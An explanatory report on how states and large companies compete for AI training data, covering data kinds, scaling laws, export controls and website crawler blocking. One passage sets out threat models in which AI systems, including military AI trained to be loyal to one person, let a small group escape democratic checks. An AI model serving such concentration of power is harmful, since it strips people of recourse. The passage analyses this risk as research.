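# Competition for AI Training Data Between States and Large Companies, and Its Effect on the Concentration of Power

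## Training data, the competitors and the meaning of concentrated power

Training data is the text, images, recordings, tasks and feedback from which an AI model learns. Companies and governments compete to get it, keep it and deny it to rivals, and the outcome affects who holds economic, political and military power. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, Forbes BiH's summary of a Forbes magazine investigation, reports that in 2026 the same Silicon Valley firms sold training data to the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and to Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance in China. Meanwhile, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Dagher (2026) adds in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that China had reportedly begun consulting its own companies about limiting exports of their key training data.

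### How a model uses data

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A developer trains it by adjusting these parameters in response to data. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer assembles a corpus, a large collection of mostly existing text, and splits it into tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training software then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason, because these all help it predict the next token.

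Post-training turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions and completes tasks. Usually the model is first trained to imitate demonstrations of good answers, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. These attempts happen in a training environment, which is a simulated workplace or set of tasks. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives slide-making as an example. A developer who wants better presentations orders a clone of PowerPoint and a grading rubric that consultants or designers helped to write, and the model makes slide decks until its scores rise. For programming, vendors buy companies' old code, including bugs and their fixes, and the model's task is to find the fix.

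Pretraining and post-training need different data, so their relative importance determines which data is worth competing for. ChinaTalk emphasizes post-training, noting that Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 share one pretrained base, so the whole improvement between them came from post-training. But this compares successive releases within a generation and doesn't show how much the base contributed to either model. The evidence on which post-training method matters more is also mixed. Mistral Large 4 owed its main gains to reinforcement learning, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from imitation. One explanation ChinaTalk offers is that Chinese developers rely more on imitating stronger models.

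### The kinds of data

| Kind | What it includes | Main use | Who can withhold it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public web text | Articles, forum posts, code, encyclopedias | Pretraining | Site owners, in part |
| Licensed works | Books, news archives, music, video | Mostly pretraining | Publishers and other rights holders |
| Interaction data | What users type, click, accept and correct | Mostly post-training | The company that runs the product |
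| Expert-made data | Demonstrations, graded problems, training environments | Post-training | Vendors, and buyers with exclusive contracts |
| Model outputs | Answers and worked solutions from another model | Mostly post-training | The other model's developer, in part |
| Government, industrial and battlefield records | Health registries, factory sensor logs, drone footage | Often specialised models | States, and firms that run the equipment |

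Developers combine several kinds of training data. In a public summary of Claude Opus 5's training content, Anthropic (2026) reports crawling the web for text and images from March 2024 to July 2026. For its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, Anthropic lists public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated.

The kinds of training data overlap. Reddit posts are public web text, but they are also licensed material, because Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to them. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) includes that deal in a survey of the market and estimates that today's large models have used less than 0.01% of the world's data. Most of the rest is in private databases and behind logins. Much of it is surely useless for training, so the figure is a poor guide to how much good material is left.

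Expert-made data used to mean labels. *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), a white paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives the example of X-ray images marked up by radiologists. Companies can now sell interaction data too. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's path through an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work. The founder of one profitable application asked friends at the Chinese developer DeepSeek for technical advice, and they suggested giving up the product and selling the data.

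### Data can be copied, chips cannot

Economists call a good nonrival when one party can use it without leaving less for others. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2019) contrast a kilogram of rice, which is gone once someone eats it, with a million labelled images, which any number of companies can train on at once. A good is excludable when its owner can keep others from using it. Jones and Tonetti suspect that large datasets are easier to keep from others than ideas are. Engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, whereas a company can encrypt its data and monitor who opens it. For example, machine learning methods are public, but each maker of self-driving cars keeps its driving data private.

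Chips are both excludable and rival. While one party computes on a chip, nobody else can use that capacity, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out in arguing for regulating AI through its hardware. The paper rates the excludability of computing power as high and that of data as medium, because copyright, contracts and criminal law don't reliably prevent people from copying data, especially across borders.

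Blocking a sale of data has a different effect from blocking a sale of chips. If the United States stops a shipment of chips to China, China has fewer chips and someone else can use the ones that weren't shipped. If it stops the sale of a training environment to a Chinese developer, American customers have the same environment as before, and they gain only if the Chinese developer cannot find or build an equivalent. The contest over data is therefore about who may exclude others and how long the exclusion works.

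Once a vendor has built a training environment, selling it to another customer costs almost nothing, as ChinaTalk notes, and its value drops as models improve, so the vendor does best by selling it widely and soon. A buyer who wants exclusive access has to make up for the lost sales. Dagher puts the price of an exclusive environment at four to five times that of a shared one. The exclusivity is only partial, because the vendor still knows which mistakes to avoid when it builds something similar for a competitor.

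Nonrivalry also has limits. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that wide use can spoil data. Test questions that leak into training sets stop working as tests, and datasets go stale or pick up material that an attacker planted. They also note that a buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it, and anyone who can examine it can copy it. They nonetheless regard data as "effectively excludable" now, because so many websites restrict crawling and AI use.

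### The competitors

Platform companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance already have users, and their search engines, social networks, shops and office software record what those users do. Most also have cloud computing and an existing way to offer a model to customers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how these advantages reinforce each other when a company builds its model into its own software, gathers usage data that improves the next product, and keeps customers who would find it expensive to move their files, workflows and staff training elsewhere.

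OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, and they started without a platform. They have research skill and strong models. Their chatbots now supply interaction data, but the companies have to crawl, license or buy much of their other training data.

Data vendors have networks of specialists and know how to turn their work into material a model can learn from. Surge AI, one of the largest, is valued at roughly $25 billion. China's vendors are younger, and accounts of them differ. Dagher, who wants Washington to ban data sales to Chinese developers, cites the American researcher Nathan Lambert, who toured Chinese laboratories in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry". By November, Huxiu was describing a funding rush. UniPat, a Chinese vendor less than a year old, was reportedly seeking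 about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, in a round led by Alibaba and joined by Tencent. Both accounts could be right, given how quickly investment has moved, though a high valuation doesn't prove that a vendor's data is good.

Rights holders bring works and legal claims over them, but often did not make the works themselves. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that in 17 of the 24 major data deals they examined, the money went only to intermediaries, such as the company that owns a newspaper or a forum.

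Among states, the United States has most of the leading vendors, many of the leading developers, and controls on chip exports. China has large platforms and a government willing to direct them. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover very large or top-ranked models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

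The European Union's leverage comes mostly from its market and its rules. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training content, in a format set by the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must describe public and private datasets and name the crawlers that collected online data, partly so that rights holders can see what a developer used.

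Smaller states may hold public records and text in their own languages that nobody else has, but they have less bargaining power. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) gives the example of Singapore, where technology made up 17.7% of the economy in 2024. The paper argues that this kind of dependence lets a foreign company discourage strict oversight by threatening to leave.

Singh and Reuel argue more broadly that companies and states can strengthen as well as weaken each other. A state can subsidize a company or regulate it, and a company can supply a state's army or evade its laws. Singh and Reuel admit that it is hard to tell whether a company that undermines a state does so intentionally.

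All of this can happen at once between the same parties. Surge AI has worked with the US Air Force on a system for searching intelligence reports, and it reportedly supplies Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, a label Tencent disputes. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026), an article on a conservative American site, takes this from a pressure group that wants such sales restricted, though the underlying sources are Forbes and federal records. A company can also lose foreign customers because it is a national asset. In June 2026 the US government ordered that foreign nationals should have no access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide. The government later lifted the controls on one of them. China's commerce ministry then discussed similar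 limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, whose models are used abroad, according to Reuters' *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models*.

### What concentrated power means

Power concentration is a shift of economic, political or military power to fewer people or organisations, with fewer checks on them. People use the phrase for quite different outcomes, and can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

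Concentrated power often means that a few firms dominate a market. By one industry count that Dagher cites, four American companies hold more than 75% of the market for expert-made data. Marciniak worries that a company's private decisions start to work like public rules, but does not treat size as wrong in itself. Marciniak sees the greatest danger where a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. A company whose model is used in schools, hospitals and offices could meet all of these conditions, while a vendor with a large market share but only a handful of rich, well-informed customers meets few of them.

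Concentrated power can also mean one state dominating others. No country today produces more than a quarter of world output. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, asks whether AI could let one country become richer than the rest of the world combined and then keep extending its lead. This looks hard, because the country would need to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading. The last condition depends on excludability, since a state that cannot keep others from copying its data or models cannot hold such a lead.

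In the remaining sense, concentrated power means that a small group escapes the checks inside its own state. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom could refuse. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. If AI systems did such work, a small group could act without persuading anyone else. 80,000 Hours is particularly concerned about military AI systems trained to be loyal to one person. The number of companies in the market hardly matters to this risk, because a country with a dozen competing AI developers could still lose its democracy this way.

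*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, treats power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, including against resistance. Concentration is extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people, and that actor or group does so and entrenches the result in an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". All three conditions must hold. 80,000 Hours defines the extreme case as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. Seizing a single government would not meet that definition by itself, because no government makes all of those decisions now.

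Nothing in today's data market comes close to either threshold. A corpus that rivals cannot copy might help its owner meet the first part of Stead and Hobbs's definition by giving it a better model than anyone else has. Disempowering people and entrenching the result would take much more, such as control of an army or of services that a society depends on.

Reducing the concentration of power in one sense can also increase it in another. 80,000 Hours concedes that closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A government that tried to break up a data monopoly by making companies hand over their corpora would face the same trade-off, since it would then hold all of them.

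## How much an advantage in data is worth

An exclusive corpus gives its owner power over rivals only if it produces a better model, or an equally good one more cheaply. If the corpus just adds more of the kind of text everyone already has, the gain is smaller than people tend to assume. The gain can be much larger if the corpus covers something missing from rivals' data.

### What more tokens buy

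Researchers measure pretraining by the model's loss on text it hasn't seen. They record the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that gave a probability of 1 to every token that came next would have a loss of zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens each. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. The researchers then fitted one formula to the final losses:

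loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The next term is the penalty for a finite model, which shrinks as N grows. The last is the penalty for finite data, which shrinks as D grows.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the large models of the time had too many parameters for their data. Most developers were training on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. To test the conclusion, the team used the same amount of computing that had trained Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times the data. This model, Chinchilla, beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The formula is named after Chinchilla, and so is the rule of thumb that developers should double the data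 whenever they double the model's size, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

The published exponents were inaccurate, however. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in one of the original charts and found that the published formula did not fit them. The original team's fitting software had stopped too early, which one of the team's lead authors later confirmed. Rounding in the printed paper made the error worse. The corrected fit has a floor of 1.8172, a model exponent of 0.3478 and a data exponent of 0.3658, with A at 482.01 and B at 2085.43.

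We can use these numbers to calculate how extra data would have affected Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The last column converts the loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

| Training tokens | Data term | Total loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
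| 1.4 trillion | 0.075 | 1.974 | 13.9% |
| 2.8 trillion (twice the data) | 0.058 | 1.957 | 14.1% |
| 14 trillion (ten times the data) | 0.032 | 1.931 | 14.5% |

Doubling the data cuts the data term of the loss by 22% but the total loss by less than 1%. Ten times the data cuts the data term by 57% and the total loss by about 2%. The total falls so little because most of it is the floor, which more data can't reduce.

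Small differences in loss can still matter a great deal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's own test text, yet the two models were very different to use. He also expects each further small gain to correspond to a larger improvement in ability as models approach the floor. So the table shows how quickly returns diminish, but it's a poor guide to how much difference users would notice.

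A developer can also make up for missing data with a larger model. Under the corrected formula, a rival stuck at 1.4 trillion tokens could match the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2.8 trillion tokens by training a model about 1.9 times as large. The two runs would need roughly the same computing power, because the work grows with parameters multiplied by tokens. But the larger model costs more to run every time a customer uses it, so at this scale the main advantage of having twice as much ordinary text is lower running costs.

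This arithmetic depends on the formula used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice on balancing model size and data, but *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one set of training runs, its errors were less than half as large as the Chinchilla formula's when predicting the effect of more data than the fit had covered. For the predictions furthest beyond the fitted data on the same runs, the two formulas did about equally well.

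### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that humans have written about 300 trillion useful tokens of public text, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The same group had estimated the stock of high-quality text at only about 10 trillion tokens in 2022, but two findings by other researchers raised the figure. Carefully filtered web pages can train models better than books and scientific papers do, and are far more plentiful, which increased the estimate fivefold. Developers can also train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The 300 trillion therefore includes repeated use of the same text.

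Villalobos and colleagues combined two projections to forecast when developers would use the whole stock. One extended the past growth of training datasets. The other started from the expected growth in computing power and assumed that developers would keep to the Chinchilla ratio. The combined forecast gave an 80% chance that developers would use all of the stock between 2026 and 2032. They would do so sooner if they "overtrained", meaning that they trained smaller models on more tokens than the ratio recommends, to make them cheap to run. At five times the recommended amount, the stock would last until 2027, and at a hundred times, only until 2025.

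Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of the estimate, also led the correction of the Chinchilla formula. He has since left Epoch to co-lead Mechanize, a startup that makes training data and environments. A shortage of free data would be good for that business, though the estimate came before his move.

The forecast window has opened, but it is unclear whether developers have reached the limit. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a model trained on the whole stock at the Chinchilla ratio would need about 5 × 10^28 arithmetic operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26, about 1/500 of that amount, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. This Chinese news report covers *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December 2026 post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. At the Chinchilla ratio, 10^26 operations would cover about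 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock. But Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author write in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that developers train frontier models on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as that ratio. At 100 times, the same number of operations would cover about 180 trillion tokens.

Running out of text would also slow progress gradually. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a data term of about 0.011 at 300 trillion tokens, a seventh of its value for Chinchilla, and doubling the stock would lower the loss by only another 0.002. These figures extrapolate to 600 times more data than any run in the original experiments, so they deserve little trust beyond the general shape of the curve. Villalobos and colleagues expected that developers with no more text could keep making their models larger, which would bring gains equivalent to scaling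 model and data together by up to two more orders of magnitude, after which progress would level off.

There are signs that returns have weakened. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reports that many people found OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointing and took it as evidence that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. Data was only one possible reason for the disappointing results.

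### Which shortages favour owners of private data

Tom Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes between shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. A shortage of quantity means too little data of a kind the developer already has, such as encyclopedia articles. A shortage of quality means that the existing examples teach the right skill but at too low a standard. A shortage of coverage means that the data leaves out some skill or knowledge, such as how to operate the machines in a particular factory.

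Davidson thinks that limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from scaling up pretraining. On this view, progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good internet text, but reinforcement learning kept the overall pace up.

The extra text that private data provides is only a modest advantage. A company with billions of private messages has more text than its rivals, but they can filter web data better, train on their existing data more than once, or build a larger model.

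The need for high-quality data has mostly favoured developers with money, since any of them can pay experts to write better demonstrations. Davidson expects this to change as models surpass the best human experts. Developers would then have no expert to copy and would have to make better examples than any that exist, for example by letting a strong model think for a long time about each one. That requires chips and an already strong model, and a library of old documents is no substitute. If Davidson is right, a shortage of such examples would favour the leading developers whether or not they own private records.

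Private data gives the largest advantage when it covers things that public data doesn't, because filtering or repeating a corpus cannot add facts that were never in it. A spreadsheet posted online shows a finished financial model but not the hours of steps that went into it, and a hospital's or factory's internal records may have no public equivalent.

Such records often belong to ordinary companies rather than AI developers, and those companies may refuse to share them. Davidson notes that promising "we will never train on your data" helps win business customers today, because a firm that hands over its records may be helping to train its competitors' software. A developer could overcome a refusal by paying the firm more than it expects to earn from its secrets, or by training a private version that works only for that firm. Either way, the original owner gets some of the gain, so coverage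 doesn't automatically concentrate power in AI companies.

AI research itself is an important exception. Public code is abundant, but little public material shows how a good researcher chooses which experiment to run. The leading developers employ such researchers and could record their screens. They can also watch their own models fail at research tasks and write new training tasks in response. Companies outside the field and governments without a laboratory have no comparable source. If AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI, this could be the most valuable private data the developers hold.

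### Whether the advantage lasts

Will Depue argues in *A Stargate for Data* (2026) that an advantage in data can last. The essay calls for a data-collection effort on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. Depue argues that every developer buys the same chips, and that frontier models have felt alike because they learned from largely the same internet. Depue expects the models to diverge as companies turn to exclusive data, and in July 2026 gave OpenAI's strength in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity as examples.

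Depue puts spending on outside data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding developers' own data collection, and forecasts more than $100 billion by 2030. That would require spending to almost double every year. Mercor, a three-year-old vendor, reportedly has about $2 billion in revenue. Depue also thinks data becomes more valuable as models improve, because a dataset that raises a model's success rate by one percentage point is worth little if the model fails half the time, but a lot if it lets the model do an entire job without help.

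The spending figures show that developers expect to gain from data, but not that they gain something their competitors lack. Vendors sell the same kinds of tasks to several developers, and firms might all have to spend more just to keep up with each other. Depue also recommends data-labelling companies as an investment and does not disclose whether he has invested in any.

From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* makes the opposite case, arguing that competitors soon copied earlier data advantages. OpenAI used human ratings to make ChatGPT conversational and helpful, and every large developer soon did the same. Search built into chatbots was also copied. Once a product exists, competitors can study it and train their own models on its outputs (distillation). This makes it easier to be second in AI than to build a second Facebook.

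The essay also quotes the venture capitalist Martin Casado, who says that the next piece of data is worth less to the leader than to a challenger. This fits the corrected scaling law, which predicts that doubling the training data lowers a 70-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.017 if it starts with 1.4 trillion tokens and by 0.007 if it starts with 14 trillion. But that reasoning is about the quantity of data, and doesn't help a challenger that cannot obtain a particular kind, such as a factory's records. The essay's examples are also features that any user could see, and it concedes that strict contracts could protect less visible data, though with drawbacks. Casado's firm invests in AI startups, which benefit if investors believe that newcomers can catch up.

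Davidson reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Current AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn a skill. If AI research produces a method that learns as efficiently as people do, 1,000 workers per occupation recording their work for four months would supply over 300 years of experience, and nobody would need a huge archive. Davidson argues that a method developed on software and mathematics would also work in hospitals or factories, because learning methods transfer well between fields even though trained models transfer poorly. AlphaZero, for example, learned both chess and Go by the same method, though a model trained on one cannot play the other. A serious data shortage would undermine Davidson's earlier forecasts of very fast AI progress, though Davidson accepts that the need for data will slow progress.

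A highly efficient learner would still need to see the work once. Efficiency reduces how much private data a developer must obtain, which makes large archives less valuable, but permission to see the work remains valuable. Depue makes the related point that no method can learn information that nobody has recorded.

### Experiments with public data

The most direct way to measure the value of a proprietary corpus would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes it. Published experiments instead measure how capable a model developers can build with data that is open to everyone.

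Patel and a co-author took the best-known public training recipe and text corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy question-answering tests. Switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one let a model reach the same score with one-twelfth of the computing power, while switching to the newer recipe cut the computing power needed only by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 corpus held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had voted for. The 2025 corpus drew on the entire web and used a trained classifier to keep the pages most likely to improve a model. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* also suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data.

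These gains came from selecting public pages, mostly from the same web archive, so they did not require exclusive data. This supports the view that skill at preparing data can substitute for owning it, although a good filter can itself be a trade secret. A serious limit, acknowledged in the paper, is that the largest runs used 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than a frontier model. Filtering may help large models less because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. The gains from filtering a fixed archive are also limited.

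Open projects have also done well at larger scale. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* reports that OLMo 3, from the American research institute AI2, matches Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. But public data isn't always openly licensed, and web archives include pages whose owners never agreed to AI training. A result like this therefore doesn't show how a developer would fare if it had to respect every refusal.

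Developers can also get more out of a fixed corpus by repeating it or by combining models trained on it. Repeating it a few times has little downside, but according to Patel's article, dozens of passes over a small, heavily filtered corpus work worse than fewer passes over a larger, rougher one. Feedbagel's *NanoGPT Slowrun Achieves 10x Data Efficiency Breakthrough in Language Model Training* reports that a group of models trained on 100 million tokens matched an ordinary model trained on a billion. The group had 18 billion parameters in all, so this method trades computing power for data, and the result is at a very small scale.

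Another option is synthetic data. Researchers on the BeyondWeb project systematically rephrased web documents and reported training 7.7 times as fast. Rephrasing improves the quantity and quality of data but can do little about missing coverage, because it only adds better-presented versions of existing text. Davidson adds that mixtures with some human-written text often still beat purely synthetic data.

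All of these methods help a developer that has chips but lacks text to catch up, but they help much less if it lacks both. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), Patel doubts that AI training has become much more data-efficient over the last few years, and thinks that developers have mainly widened and improved their training data.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI's November 2026 publication gave outsiders a rare view of a leading developer's pretraining. It included figures for loss on a part of the company's own code that it kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

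More tokens alone are unlikely to explain a fall of 0.156, which is twice the entire data term that the corrected Chinchilla formula gives for 1.4 trillion tokens. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of text, but the gap is large. OpenAI credits long-term research and investment in computing power, with a smaller contribution from AI automating some of the work. It doesn't mention new data, but that is only weak evidence that new data didn't contribute, because "research" could include better filtering or synthetic text.

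A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up on computing power. If so, an exclusive corpus had little to do with the break in the trend. The measurement may also exaggerate the break. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reports the researcher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact, but doubts that it is one. OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

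Mowshowitz also reports that Microsoft measured a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on the same test of OpenAI's own code, close to the result for the base of OpenAI's recent GPT-5.6 Sol. This counts against the idea that private data had put OpenAI beyond its rivals' reach. But Microsoft is not a typical rival, because it owns GitHub, where much of the world's software is stored, and it had OpenAI's permission to use the test.

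Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the effect of training after pretraining, the stage at which exclusive data probably matters most. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904, and the later o3 has 0.902. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, they score 127, 142.5 and 149, as IT之家 reports from Kaplan's post. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. The large gains from GPT-4o to o3 must have come after pretraining, from reinforcement learning on graded tasks. OpenAI's choice of tasks, the training method and the computing power used all contributed, but the scores don't show how much each did.

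## Access to the public web: blocked crawlers and paid licences

Most pretraining text comes from public web pages. Until 2023, few site owners tried to stop AI developers from copying those pages. Many now do, and some charge for access that used to be free.

### From a web page to a corpus

A crawler is a program that starts from a list of web addresses, saves the pages it finds, and follows their links to new pages. Large developers run their own crawlers. Others download the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has stored hundreds of billions of pages since 2008. Developers then filter the pages to remove duplicates, junk and personal details such as addresses. C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, which anyone can download, are filtered versions of Common Crawl's archives.

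The oldest way for site owners to object to crawling is robots.txt, a file dating from the mid-1990s in which an owner names crawlers and lists the parts of the site that each should avoid. Crawlers identify themselves by name, for example GPTBot for OpenAI and ClaudeBot for Anthropic. The file has no legal force, although all the major search engines follow it. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, point out that it suits AI badly, because owners can specify who may visit but not what visitors may do with the text. An owner who welcomes search engines but not AI training has to find and list the name of every AI crawler. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites banned crawler names that Anthropic says are not its own but did not ban ClaudeBot.

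An owner can also ban crawling in the site's terms of service. These are a contract in ordinary language, so they can allow crawling for search but forbid it for AI training. Most crawlers ignore them, though the terms may help the owner in court.

The owner can also refuse to send the page, either through the site's own server or through a company such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains and can block crawlers for many sites at once. Some crawlers get around these blocks by disguising themselves. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a better permission system, Cloudflare documented in August 2025 that the AI search company Perplexity was doing this by using undeclared crawler names and changing networks. Logins are harder to evade. Reddit is shifting to a "logged-in experience" as its search traffic dries up, according to an October 2026 TechCrunch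 headline listed in Owen (2026), *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content*.

### How much of the web is closed

Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative audited about 14,000 web domains behind the training corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each corpus, 3,950 in total after removing duplicates, and added 10,000 random domains from the 10.1 million that appear in all three. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to collect monthly copies of each domain's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

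In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites that fully blocked at least one of the crawlers in the study. By April 2024, that share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest domains, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The rise began right after OpenAI and Google introduced crawler names that site owners could block. A larger share of tokens, about 45% in C4, came from sites whose terms of service restricted crawling or AI use.

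These totals overstate what any one developer lost, because a site counted as closed if it blocked at least one crawler on the list. Most of these sites blocked OpenAI, and far fewer blocked smaller developers. A later count, in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), covers the top one million websites.

| Crawler operator | Share of tokens blocked in C4's largest domains, April 2024 | Share of top million sites blocking, August/September 2025 |
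| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 25.9% | 10.6% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| Google, for AI | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Cohere | 4.9% | not counted |
| Meta | 4.1% | not counted |
| Google, for search | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The 2024 and 2025 columns measure blocking differently, so the lower figures for 2025 don't mean that blocking fell. The 2024 column covers only the biggest sources and weights each by its amount of text, whereas the 2025 column counts a small shop's website and a national newspaper's equally. The 2025 study found that the share of sites blocking OpenAI's crawler had risen since 2023, while the share blocking Google's search crawler had stayed flat.

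Blocking on this scale hardly reduces the volume of text available. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, removing 7% of the 1.4 trillion training tokens of a model with 70 billion parameters would raise its loss by only 0.002. If the developer also had to obey the terms of service, removing 45% of the tokens would raise the loss by about 0.018, roughly as much as doubling the data would have lowered it.

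That calculation treats the missing text as average, which it isn't. Among the largest domains, news sites had fully blocked crawlers from nearly 45% of their tokens by April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier. A developer who respects every refusal therefore gets an older corpus with less news and forum discussion. The corpus may also be less reliable. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) tested how sites respond to a crawler that calls itself Anthropic-AI. About 18% of reputable news sites appeared to refuse it, compared with 10% of misinformation sites. Anthropic-AI is one of the names that Anthropic disowns, so the test is better evidence of what site owners wanted than of what Anthropic's real crawler could reach.

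In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default. Over the next six months, nearly seven times as many websites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). A year later, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced stricter defaults for Cloudflare's customers from 15 September 2026. On new sites, the defaults would block crawlers that collect training data from pages with advertisements but allow search crawlers. Crawlers that do both would count as both, so customers who block training would also block Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's main crawlers unless they chose otherwise.

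In July 2025, Cloudflare began a private test of Pay Per Crawl, a feature that lets site owners charge AI crawlers for access. Since June 2026, owners have been able to vary the price by request and leave some pages free, according to Cloudflare's list of product changes. Cloudflare sells tools for managing crawlers, so it benefits when site owners see crawlers as a problem.

The largest AI developers back a milder approach, in which a site owner could refuse AI training with one robots.txt entry instead of one for each company. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft on 30 October 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards and had been working on AI preferences for nearly two years, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* reports that Anthropic is adopting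 the entry now, while OpenAI plans to follow within months and Google in 2027. Microsoft also supports it.

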